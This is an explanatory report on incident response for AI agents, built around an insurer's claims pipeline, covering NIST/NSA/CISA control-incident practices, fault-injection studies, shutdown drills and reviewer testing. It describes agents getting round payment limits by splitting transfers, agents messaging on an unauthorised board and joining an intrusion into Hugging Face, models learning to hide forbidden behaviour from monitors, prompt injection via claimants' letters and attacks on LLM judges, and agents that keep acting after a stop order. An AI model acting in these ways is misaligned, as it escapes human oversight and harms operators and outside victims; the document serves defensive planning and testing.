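| Level | Example | What staff may do without asking | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule blocks a payment that has no fraud clearance | Hold the claim | The agent's owner, the next working day |
| 2 | Wrong transfers are waiting at the bank | Cancel them and cut off the payment agent | The owner, within an hour |
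| 3 | Money has reached strangers | Stop the whole pipeline | The head of claims and the bank, at once |
| 4 | Nobody knows how far the fault has spread, or an agent keeps acting after a stop | Ask the bank to block the account | The managing director, at once |

The employee on duty should have the authority to stop the whole pipeline, although many companies would reserve that decision for a manager. In the example of the bank that executes transfers immediately, a faulty agent sends 12 payments a minute, each of 1,500. Reaching the manager takes ten minutes, during which a real fault costs 180,000, while a needless stop costs 10,000. By the threshold formula, stopping without asking is better once a real fault is more than about 5 percent likely, even if the manager always decides correctly. The employee also needs to know that nobody will punish her for a needless stop, or she will wait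 for more certainty than the calculation requires. Restarting is less urgent and can need a manager's consent.

Stopping a component can also do damage. Saul describes companies that improvised their response and harmed themselves more than the attacker had, for example by killing an agent in a way that corrupted the data of downstream programs. He recommends a decision tree for each component that lists the options, the business cost of each, and who is authorised to accept that cost. His advice is based on experience with customers, and he gives no figures on how much such preparation helps.

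The plan must also say how long the insurer keeps its logs. This should be longer than the average time to detection, which is the minimum Saul suggests. If faults take 30 days to discover on average, and a fault not yet found is equally likely to be found on any given day, 37 percent of faults will take longer than 30 days to discover. By then, the log of how they began will be gone if logs are kept for only 30 days. Keeping logs for 90 days reduces this to 5 percent. But the claims contain medical details and bank data, so long retention creates a privacy risk. Participants at the NIST workshop where Saul spoke raised the same conflict, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The insurer could keep the full logs under restricted access and let most staff see only claim numbers and times.

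### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (which is responsible for civilian cyber security) published ten voluntary practices for AI developers. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires the term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to set the limits of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused primarily by a prompt injection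 or a back door deliberately planted in the model. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

Applied to the insurer, the definition gives results like these:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| The payment agent splits 12,000 into three transfers, which avoids the need for a manager's signature | Control incident |
| The bank's interface blocks the same attempt | Near-miss |
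| A claimant hides an instruction in a letter, and the agent obeys it | Attack, not a control incident |
| The intake agent reads 840,00 as 84,000 | Probably neither, since the agent has not got round any limit |

As the last row shows, "control incident" is a narrow term. Most of the faults that would cost an insurer money are ordinary errors, which a plan covering only control incidents would leave out.

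### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages. The examples for the later stages come from a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Minimal permissions, a short list of permitted network addresses, computing environments that serve one run only |
| | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, independent auditors |
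| Detect | 3. Monitoring | A defined boundary for each agent, monitoring of the model, harness, host computer and network |
| | 4. Secure monitors | Logs that agents cannot reach, test attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Time-stamped logs that resist tampering, copies of the model and its environment |
| | 6. Shutdown | An automatic stop for affected runs, a pause for similar agents, withdrawal of credentials |
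| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding from trusted copies, replaying the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even on the way to another target |
| | 9. Government | Reports that the law requires, then voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses |
| | 10. The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

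In the first stage, developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, so a written limit on the agent's task is only one of several controls. NIST, NSA and CISA also want a policy that links defined scenarios to intended responses, and software that enforces it automatically, much as the insurer's severity table authorises certain actions in advance. Developers should start or resume a run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, though one assessment may cover several runs. The agencies ask for severity scores but leave a common scale to future work, so two companies could score the same incident differently.

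For detection, the practices recommend canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task touches. The insurer could invent a claimant with a real account number, and any payment to that account would almost certainly mean trouble. The agencies also warn that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. A language model used as a judge is especially exposed, since the sentence that misled the payment agent could also mislead the judge.

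The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the response stage calls for shutdown policies that also apply when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. As with Control Room, that is sensible for a training run but not for a shuttle. Practices 5 and 6 can also conflict, because rebuilding a compromised computer erases the evidence of what happened on it. Once the insurer has cut off the payment agent, the insurer has time to copy the evidence before rebuilding, but if money is still leaving, the copying has to wait. Investigators should verify the key facts themselves and cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the incident, which reduces the risk of shared errors but does not remove it.

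If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor catches it doing something forbidden, the model may learn to do the same thing in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body. Near-misses are useful mainly for sharing, because they reveal weak controls before anyone is harmed. Voluntary reports should describe what the agent did without authorisation and why, as well as which systems it entered.

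These practices are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and insurers to use them as a benchmark for what is reasonable. The lawyers also point out that the agencies do not discuss legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A company that wants this protection for its investigation has to arrange it before the incident.

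### Who is left out

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's practices address the laboratories but not the organisations their agents harm. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and his own tally is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

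In the July incident, according to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so the organisation that saw the damage was not the one that could stop the agents.

Outside parties may also hear of an incident too late to investigate it. The Mitiga executive reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Logs are typically kept for 90 days, so an organisation that learns of a breach after 84 days has six days to save the first entries. After four months, those entries have been gone for about a month.

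The criticism is partly fair. The practices for developers include notifying affected parties and accepting reports from them, and an outside organisation could not apply most of the technical controls to somebody else's agent. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the guidance is particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, where a narrow audience makes sense. CISA and its partners had already written *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026) for organisations that adopt agents. But a company that runs no agents and finds one in its systems gets little help from either document.

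For such a company, the incident is an intrusion, so the company can follow its usual intrusion plan with a few additions. The Mitiga executive recommends keeping audit logs for longer, revoking the access that the agent obtained, and searching for anything it left behind, such as published software packages or notes for other agents. The victim has to revoke that access itself, because the developer can revoke only credentials under its own control. The executive also notes that the monitoring practices omit records of logins and access keys, which are valuable because the receiving system writes them itself.

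### When nobody knows the cause yet

A second objection to excluding hostile instructions is that responders often cannot tell at first whether an agent acted on its own or followed an attacker. If the payment agent sends money to an account mentioned in a letter, it may have copied the wrong number or followed an instruction hidden in the letter, and finding out which might take a day. Japan AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) makes the related point that people may not recognise an AI incident as one when it happens. Security teams often detect a cyber security incident and learn only later that an AI system caused it.

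The exclusion is still useful after the investigation. An agent that evades limits on its own may need retraining or tighter permissions, while one that obeys text in a letter needs a different way of handling its input. Statistics that combined the two would hide this difference. The exclusion is much less useful in the first hour, when the insurer must cut off the agent in either case. The agencies' own shutdown practice does not require establishing the cause first, so the objection applies more to the definition than to the response.

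NIST's future guidance may have the same problem. MeriTalk reports that the institute is considering splitting it into one part on cyber security incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A responder who doesn't know the cause won't know which part to follow. The insurer can avoid this by using one procedure for the first hour, recording the cause as "unknown", and classifying the incident later.

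### The Japanese and Coalition frameworks

Japan's AI Safety Institute adds a way to judge how ready an organisation is. Its framework has two criteria: observability, meaning how well people can follow what an AI system does and why, and controllability, meaning how well they can limit the effects. Together these give four situations:

| | The organisation can control the system | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
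| **It can observe the system** | The ideal | Staff see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **It cannot** | Staff can intervene but may stop too much | Nobody manages the system |

If the insurer can stop each of its agents but has no record of their handoffs, it is in the lower left. It may then have to stop all four because it can't tell which one is at fault, while better logs would let it stop only that one.

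The two criteria leave out time. Staff who can stop a system within ten minutes have enough control for the insurer, but not for a shuttle that has 1.5 seconds to avoid a pedestrian. An organisation using the table should therefore ask whether it can observe and control a system before harm occurs.

The framework allows for differences between organisations, including small firms where one person looks after both security and AI. Japan AISI presents it as a set of concepts, not a list of best practices, which leaves room for differences between sectors. Its main use cases are types of technology, such as agents and systems that search documents before answering, so it does not describe those differences.

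Japan AISI also envisages an AI "incident judge" that would infer the causes of an incident and decide how to limit the damage. Using it to infer causes seems premature, as the best tools still pick the wrong step in about two out of three long logs. It could reasonably place a temporary hold on a payment, because staff can easily lift the hold.

*AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is closer to a working plan. It covers types of incident, a response plan, roles, and playbooks, which are instructions prepared for particular incidents. It assigns roles with a RACI table, which lists who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. For stopping the payment agent, the employee on duty might be responsible, the head of claims accountable, the bank's contact consulted and customer service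 informed. Each task should have only one accountable person, since two may each wait for the other to act.

A RACI table can work across sectors because each organisation fills in its own names. A hospital might make a senior doctor accountable for switching off an agent that doses medicine, while a shuttle operator might give that responsibility to its safety manager. But the table does not show how fast those people must act. An organisation could adopt the Coalition's roles and playbooks, check for gaps using the Japanese criteria, and set deadlines based on its own hazard analysis.

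### How much people can review

All of these plans rely on people, and people can review only so much. The monitor in the earlier example raised 2,093 alarms a day, of which 95 were real. If a first look at each alarm takes four minutes, the daily work is:

2,093 × 4 / 60 = 139.5 hours

That is about 18 people working eight hours each without a break, or 24 if each spends only six of those hours reviewing. The first look only sorts the alarms. If it passes on all 95 real faults and a tenth of the false alarms, the remaining 295 cases each need a 20-minute full review, which adds about 98 hours.

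An insurer with six reviewers, each working six hours a day on alarms, can check 540 alarms a day, about a quarter of the total. If the reviewers chose alarms at random, they would find about 25 of the 95 faults. Better filtering can help more than hiring. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the first look would take only 13 hours.

Even a large enough team will miss faults because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. If the screen shows the agent's proposed amount next to an "approve" button, a reviewer is likely to look for reasons why the amount is right. She is more likely to notice an error if she enters her own figure before seeing the agent's. Real faults are also so rare that a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 95 percent of the time. The insurer therefore needs to measure the share of real faults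 that reviewers recognise, not their overall accuracy. It can estimate this share by mixing known faults into the queue.

Fatigue reduces that share during a shift. Suppose reviewers recognise 95 percent of real faults at the start of the day and 75 percent at the end, or 85 percent on average. They would then miss about 14 of the 95 faults that raised alarms. Since the monitor had already missed 5 out of 100, the insurer would stop only about 81 percent of all faults. Shorter shifts and a change of task help, but they require more people. A second reviewer helps less if she can see the first reviewer's verdict.

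Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, warns more broadly in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that investigating after the event no longer scales, because an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time anyone looks. Whether this is true depends on how fast the system works. The insurer's agents process 125 claims an hour and need eight hours to process a thousand, so a team that works quickly can keep up. With faster agents, people can only set the rules in advance and review what a program has already held.

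The plan must also cover what happens when no reviewer answers. If an approval request expires after an hour, the payment agent should keep holding the payment rather than treat silence as consent. The delay will eventually harm the claimant, so the request should pass to a second person before that happens.

### When the agents belong to several organisations

When some of the agents belong to others, the insurer's options depend on which of the three governance tiers in Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework applies. For the insurer, the tiers would look roughly like this:

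| Who governs the agents | Example | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The insurer's four claims agents | Stop, inspect, restore and restart them |
| Several, under an agreement | A garage chain's agent that submits invoices under a contract | Block the agent's access and require the chain to act and hand over its logs |
| Several, without an agreement | A claimant's own agent that argues about the payout | Refuse or slow its messages and complain to whoever runs it |

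Even the first tier is rarely complete. Because the insurer rents its agents' model, it can't prevent an update. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the NIST workshop found that vendors often hold the technical records and the means of repair, and called for contracts with audit rights, duties to notify customers of incidents, and commitments to provide evidence. The insurer's contract might also include a phone line staffed at night and advance notice of every model update.

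In the second tier, the insurer depends on how quickly another company acts. Suppose a garage chain's agent starts sending four false invoices a minute. The insurer needs 15 minutes to notice and telephone the chain, whose staff take another 35 to confirm the problem and stop the agent. By then 200 false invoices have arrived. If the insurer instead blocks the agent's access as soon as it notices the problem, perhaps ten minutes in, only 40 arrive. Defining the block's triggers in the contract makes it fairer to both sides, because the chain loses business during a block and any delay costs the insurer money.

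The two companies' evidence can be hard to combine. If the chain's clock runs three minutes behind the insurer's, an invoice can appear to have left the garage before the customer asked for it, and investigators may blame the wrong agent. The companies should synchronise their clocks and attach the same claim number to every message. They should also agree in advance which parts of their logs they will share, since each will be reluctant to hand over customers' data during a dispute about who has to pay.

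In the third tier, the insurer may not know whom to call. It can still limit how many messages each sender may submit and refuse to let an outside agent's statement trigger a payment without independent evidence. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work, and MeriTalk notes that the institute has set no deadlines. Until there are rules on this, the insurer can most dependably control agents it doesn't own at the point where their messages enter its system.

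## Testing whether the response works

The insurer now has monitors, a circuit breaker, a fallback and an incident plan. Even if it has tested each one, it may not know whether they work together, because most of them do nothing until something goes wrong. AT&T's network failed because of a fault in similar code, which ran only when a neighbouring switch came back into service.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

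Suppose each of the insurer's four agents handles 99 percent of its test claims correctly. These tests would still miss an error where one agent writes an amount in cents and the next reads it as euros, since both would pass their own tests. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Testing the agents separately also leaves out the monitor, the bank and the employee on duty at night.

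In fault injection, a tester causes a fault on purpose and observes how the whole system responds. Engineers first did this to processors and memory, and later to networks and online services, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues recount in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). Some companies now inject faults into systems that are serving customers, a practice called chaos engineering.

Before agents ran on language models, Ezekiel and Lomuscio combined fault injection with model checking, in which a program searches every state that a formal model of the system can reach (*Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*). The insurer can still do this for parts with fixed rules, such as its circuit breaker. Nobody can list all the states of a language model, so the agents need repeated trials.

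### A test plan

The hazard analysis already lists the losses that matter, so it is the best source of faults to inject. For the insurer, the plan might begin like this:

| Where | Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Remove one invoice line from the claim record | The sum check holds the claim before anyone approves it |
| Tool | Confirm a transfer that the bank has rejected | The comparison with the bank statement raises an alarm within an hour |
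| Memory | Add a false note that a garage has changed its account | A rule blocks payment to the unregistered account |
| Service | Make the rented model unavailable | Staff pay the most urgent claims by hand within four hours |

The insurer should write down the required response before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever happens. It then needs to measure more than whether the claims came out right. Suppose the tester corrupts every claim record from ten o'clock onwards, using invented claims and a test account at the bank:

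| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection | An alarm after 20 minutes |
| Time to containment | 26 minutes until the last corrupted record |
| Spread | 54 records, which three agents used |
| Harm | Six wrong payments, worth 9,000 |
| Quality after recovery | 94 percent of new claims correct, compared with 98 percent before |

The last row suggests that some wrong data remained after the repair, perhaps in an agent's memory. A test that ended when the agents restarted would have missed this.

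Agents also make mistakes without an injected fault, so the tester has to run the same claims without one for comparison. The tester must then confirm that each fault reached its target, because counting runs it never affected as successes would make a system look more robust than it is. Of the 16,200 faulty runs that Zhou and colleagues scheduled for their main experiment, 318 ended before the fault could take effect.

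Test suites often contain only obvious faults, such as a tool that returns an error message. The blog post *The Fault You Never Inject* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an agent that handles every outage in testing but then gives wrong answers for a week because a working service returns outdated data. It recommends building a library of plausible but wrong tool outputs.

Software for such tests exists but is incomplete. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can corrupt model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and it records matching logs of runs with and without the fault. Its developers are still working on memory and coordination faults, and users have to compare the logs themselves.

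### Faulty instructions do the most damage

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems. They changed the agents' instructions, rewrote their outputs before they reached the recipient, or misdirected their messages. MetaGPT wrote programs (164 tasks), Table-Critic answered questions about tables (400 tasks), and Camel shopped on a simulated website (251 tasks). Each system ran once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. Only MetaGPT had a message system in which the researchers could inject the three communication faults, so the design allows at most about 20,500 runs with a fault. They don't report the total number of runs.

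The robustness score is the number of tasks solved with the fault divided by the number solved without it. The ranges in the table cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| An agent must trust another's output unconditionally | 0% | 6–71% |
| The user's task is contradictory or vague | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An agent's instructions merge two conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
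| The plan contains impossible steps | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Messages repeat, loop or go to the wrong agents | Over 93% | – |

Unconditional trust also reduced Camel's score to zero. A collapse is hardly surprising, because the researchers tell a checking agent not to check and then insert errors for it to miss. Table-Critic kept 71 percent of its successes with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, but only 6 percent with GPT-5. GPT-5 obeyed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked anyway. An insurer that upgrades its model could therefore lose some protection it was unaware of.

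Ordinary code gave the most dependable protection. MetaGPT's filter caught every repeated or looping message. Automatic retries and format checks corrected all the tool errors they responded to, although in the weakest case the system then completed only about 61 percent of those tasks. MetaGPT also keeps all messages in a shared pool where later agents can look up lost information. When information went missing, MetaGPT retained over 90 percent of its successes, while Camel, which has no such pool, retained about 67 percent.

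Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's resistance to bad plans to its loop, in which a judge examines each answer and sends faulty ones back. This is plausible, but the systems also worked on different tasks, and a bad plan may harm a program more than an answer about a table. The paper gives no figures for the protections' overhead. A judge needs at least one more model call per answer, whereas a filter for duplicates needs none.

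### Incomplete messages are the hardest to notice

*When Messages Go Wrong*, from October 2026, covers only communication faults, but on a larger scale. Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, programming and office work. They used three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two sizes of Qwen) and three arrangements of agents. In the main experiment, they either dropped the request to a working agent or interfered with the evidence that agent passed on, which they dropped, delayed, shortened, corrupted or replaced with an old copy.

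Of the 15,882 runs that received a fault, 80.2 percent failed. This figure includes tasks that the agents would have failed without the fault. Success on some tasks also required the expected evidence to have arrived, so a run with the right answer could still count as a failure.

Shortened messages had the highest failure rate, at 85.5 percent, and their failures were also the hardest to notice. A failure is silent if the run continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent overall, compared with 76.2 percent of those involving shortened messages and none of those where the evidence was lost entirely or arrived too late. A monitor can detect a missing claim record far more easily than a record that lacks one of its invoices.

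The most harmful fault also depended on the task. In one arrangement, corrupted evidence ruined 99.6 percent of shopping runs but only 3.1 percent of programming runs. Missing content ruined 53 percent of the shopping runs and all of the programming runs. An insurer therefore can't choose its tests based on which fault did the most harm to someone else's agents.

The best arrangement, called flat, succeeded in 53 percent of faulty runs, compared with about 3 percent for the other two. In the flat arrangement, the working agent also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent by a second route. The researchers interfered with the evidence only after this copy was sent, so much of the advantage is built into the experiment. When they introduced the fault before the routes divided, the advantage was below 0.7 percentage points. The result supports a second route for evidence more than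 it supports flat structures in general, which did worse than hierarchies in Huang and colleagues' tests.

Another 1,098 runs tested two protections. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if it isn't.

| Fault | Success without protection | What raised it to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | Resending |
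| Duplicate message | 0% | Ignoring duplicates |
| Missing content | 55.6% | Checking and fetching again |
| Corrupted identity | 50.0% | Checking and fetching again |
| Old message repeated | 100% | Nothing needed |

The two protections recovered entirely different failures, so a system needs both. Fetching the evidence again works only if the fault doesn't affect the new delivery. When the fault affected the new delivery too, a simple chain of agents failed in all 18 runs despite both protections.

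Fetching evidence again only after a failed check, instead of every time, saved two web requests per healthy run, or 13 to 15 percent, without any extra model calls. The insurer should measure how far errors spread as well as final results. In a separate test of the flat arrangement, every faulty run succeeded, but in 97.2 percent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

### Stand-down drills

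Besides testing whether a system detects faults, organisations can run a stand-down drill to test whether people can stop it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes the drill as a check that, after an order to stop, agents have lost access to every system and are no longer doing anything. It argues that organisations should give agents no access until they pass, and should test them as a team. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this.

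Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests withdrawing permission halfway through a set of harmless simulated changes, some of which are still in a queue. The insurer could do it like this:

1. The tester gives the agents invented claims and a test account at the bank, and waits until the payment agent has started sub-agents and queued several transfers.
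2. The employee on duty orders the stop in the same way as she would in a real incident.
3. Somebody outside the team checks the bank's own records for new transfers, queued transfers and attempts to log in.
4. The observer keeps watching for longer than any credential remains valid. If credentials last ten minutes, five quiet minutes prove little.
5. The team checks that the logs are complete and that no claim is stuck halfway.

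The drill can't confirm that an agent has stopped from the agent's own statement or from the insurer's dashboard, which may show only the agents the insurer knows about. The drill should also cover the connections around the agents. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that an emergency stop may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers that run their models.

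Passing a drill with cooperative agents is weak evidence that the response would work on agents that resist. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The insurer can make its drill harder by replacing one agent with a program that ignores the order and keeps trying every password it holds. This tests whether the bank refuses the connection, though a capable model might find a route that the program's author overlooked.

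For a shuttle, the drill belongs on a closed track with a marked level crossing, which the shuttle should clear before it stops.

### Testing the reviewers

Human reviewers are part of the response, so they need tests too. Airport security services have long used software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. The insurer tests its reviewers in a similar way, by adding invented claims that contain known errors to their review queue.

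The planted errors must resemble real ones and arrive at all hours, including the end of a shift. They should also be rare. If a fifth of the queue were planted errors, reviewers would see far more faults than usual and probably become more alert, so the test would overstate their normal performance. A program has to block every planted payment before it reaches the bank, in case the reviewer approves it.

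A small test gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 34 of 40 planted errors, their success rate is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent. With 340 out of 400, the interval narrows to about 81 to 88 percent. The queue should also contain unusual but sound claims, because a reviewer who rejected everything would find every planted error.

Reviewers should know that these tests happen and that the results will not be used to punish individuals. If most reviewers miss the same error, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness.

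### How many trials are enough

Suppose the insurer injects 300 faults and its response handles all of them. An unhandled failure would have been a fault that did harm because the response missed it or came too late. If the probability of such a failure is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this equals 5 percent:

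(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.0099

The true rate is therefore probably below about 1 percent. The shortcut 3 / *n* comes from this reasoning, and the insurer also used it before returning its agent to service.

Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how often faults occur and what each one costs. If the insurer's agents produce 100 faulty handoffs a day, at most about one a day would get past the response. At an average cost of 200, the insurer can bear that loss, and it can correct many of the errors later. For this kind of document processing, 300 trials may be enough, as long as people still approve the largest payments.

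Now suppose that a fleet of shuttles experiences ten sensor faults a day at moments when a pedestrian is ahead. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the fleet could hit somebody every ten days. At 1 in 100,000, this would happen about once in 27 years. To establish that rate, the operator would need:

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 trials without a single unhandled failure

At five minutes each, the trials would occupy one test track day and night for almost three years. If one trial failed, the operator would need about 475,000 trials to support the same claim. If engineers change the software to correct the failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. The operator therefore has to rely on simulation and on fallbacks simple enough to verify by analysis.

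A response that meets the insurer's limit can also fail the test. With a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, a response has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

The bound applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 300 trials cover ten types of fault with 30 trials each, the bound for any single type is about 10 percent. A test of 300 crashes would give no bound for messages with missing content.

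### When repeated trials are not independent

Running a test again is cheaper than writing a new one, so testers often repeat a few cases many times. If the insurer runs 30 claims ten times each, it has 300 results but may have much less information, because a claim that is easy once will probably be easy again. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

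Here *m* is the number of runs per claim and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same claim, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1 percent to slightly more than 5 percent. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 30.

Zhou and colleagues ran every case three times, so they grouped the results by task when they calculated their margins of error. A test without failures can't show how correlated repeated runs are, because all its results are the same. The cautious choice is to count different claims instead of runs, though even these aren't fully independent if they all involve the same garage or form.

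### Faults that nobody imagined

The most serious objection to fault injection is that testers inject only the faults they have thought of. The insurer's plan would have included a mix-up between cents and euros only if somebody had already suspected one.

Near misses are useful for testing because they are real faults. If the bank blocked a duplicate transfer in March, the tester can replay the logged events without the block and see whether the insurer's own monitor would have caught the transfer. Near misses also help estimate the chance that the next fault will be of a new type. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts this chance at roughly the share of past faults whose type has occurred only once. If the insurer has recorded 200 faults and near misses, and 10 of them are the only ones of their type, the next fault has about a 1 in 20 chance of being a new type, assuming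 conditions stay the same.

Programs can also search for failures that people overlook. Coverage-guided fuzzing generates many unusual inputs and keeps those that lead to behaviour earlier tests had not reached. *FLARE* (2026) applies this to multi-agent systems. Test coverage is hard to measure in such a system because nobody has yet mapped its full range of behaviour. The method also needs a definition of failure, which is hard to obtain when the intended behaviour is scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files.

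### From the test environment to real work

A system can pass every test and still fail in its first week of use, because simulated banks answer promptly and simulated claimants write clearly, while real ones may not. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm.

One such stage is shadow operation, in which the system receives real inputs but none of its actions take effect. For example, the repaired payment agent prepares transfers that nobody sends. Natural faults are too rare to rely on alone, so the tester should also inject faults into the shadow system. With 3,000 claims a day and one fault per 1,000 claims, collecting 300 natural faults would take 100 days.

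Shadow operation can't show how the world would have reacted to the agent's actions. If a shadow agent asks a claimant for a missing invoice, the claimant never receives the question. If a human driver brakes before a shuttle's planner running in the background does, nobody learns whether the planner would have stopped in time.

As with a repaired agent, the next stage is to give the response real authority over a small share of the work, such as 5 percent of claims with a limit on each payment. The insurer can also inject some faults at this stage, because a short delay harms nobody. For example, it could disconnect the fraud-check agent on a quiet afternoon and confirm that claims wait in the queue. A shuttle operator should not disable a sensor while passengers are on board.

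Test results also go out of date when the provider changes the model, as the difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 shows. Repeating all 300 trials after every small update may cost too much. A shorter test with a subset of 30 different faults would show no failures only about 4 percent of the time if the true failure rate were 10 percent, but about three-quarters of the time if it were 1 percent. The insurer could use the short test to decide whether the updated agents may handle small claims, and require the full test before the agents make larger payments.

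## Vehicles, medical devices, industrial plant and robot teams

If an insurer stops its payment agent unnecessarily, some claimants have to wait. Stopping a machine can do far more damage, because a stopped car may block an ambulance and a stopped insulin pump deprives its wearer of the insulin they need to survive. When choosing a response for a machine, it helps to ask how soon someone could be harmed, what the safe state is, who can intervene in time, and what the rules require.

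### The minimal risk condition of a driverless car

A driverless car that can't continue its trip is supposed to bring itself into a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading because it refers only to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and safety is explicitly outside the standard's scope.

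In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues, as he has for years, that the definition of a "minimal risk condition" should set a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. If a car simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he would arguably classify it as level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car handles its own failures. SAE may soon change the term to "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim.

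A car in trouble has two main options. It can stay where it is, which blocks the lane and exposes it to traffic from behind, or it can pull over, which means moving although something has gone wrong. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how a program selected one of these options for the General Motors subsidiary's driverless cars after a collision, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The cars pulled over in many cases and remained stationary in others.

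### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
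| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 kilometres per hour |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her along |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 | Slipping wheels trigger a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided the collision. The more instructive mistake came after the car had stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over, the set response for that case. The pedestrian was largely hidden from the car's laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

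The investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car did what its designers had intended for a different kind of collision, so a monitor for broken components would have detected little. A cruder check finally stopped the car by detecting that the wheels were not moving it as they should. The manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

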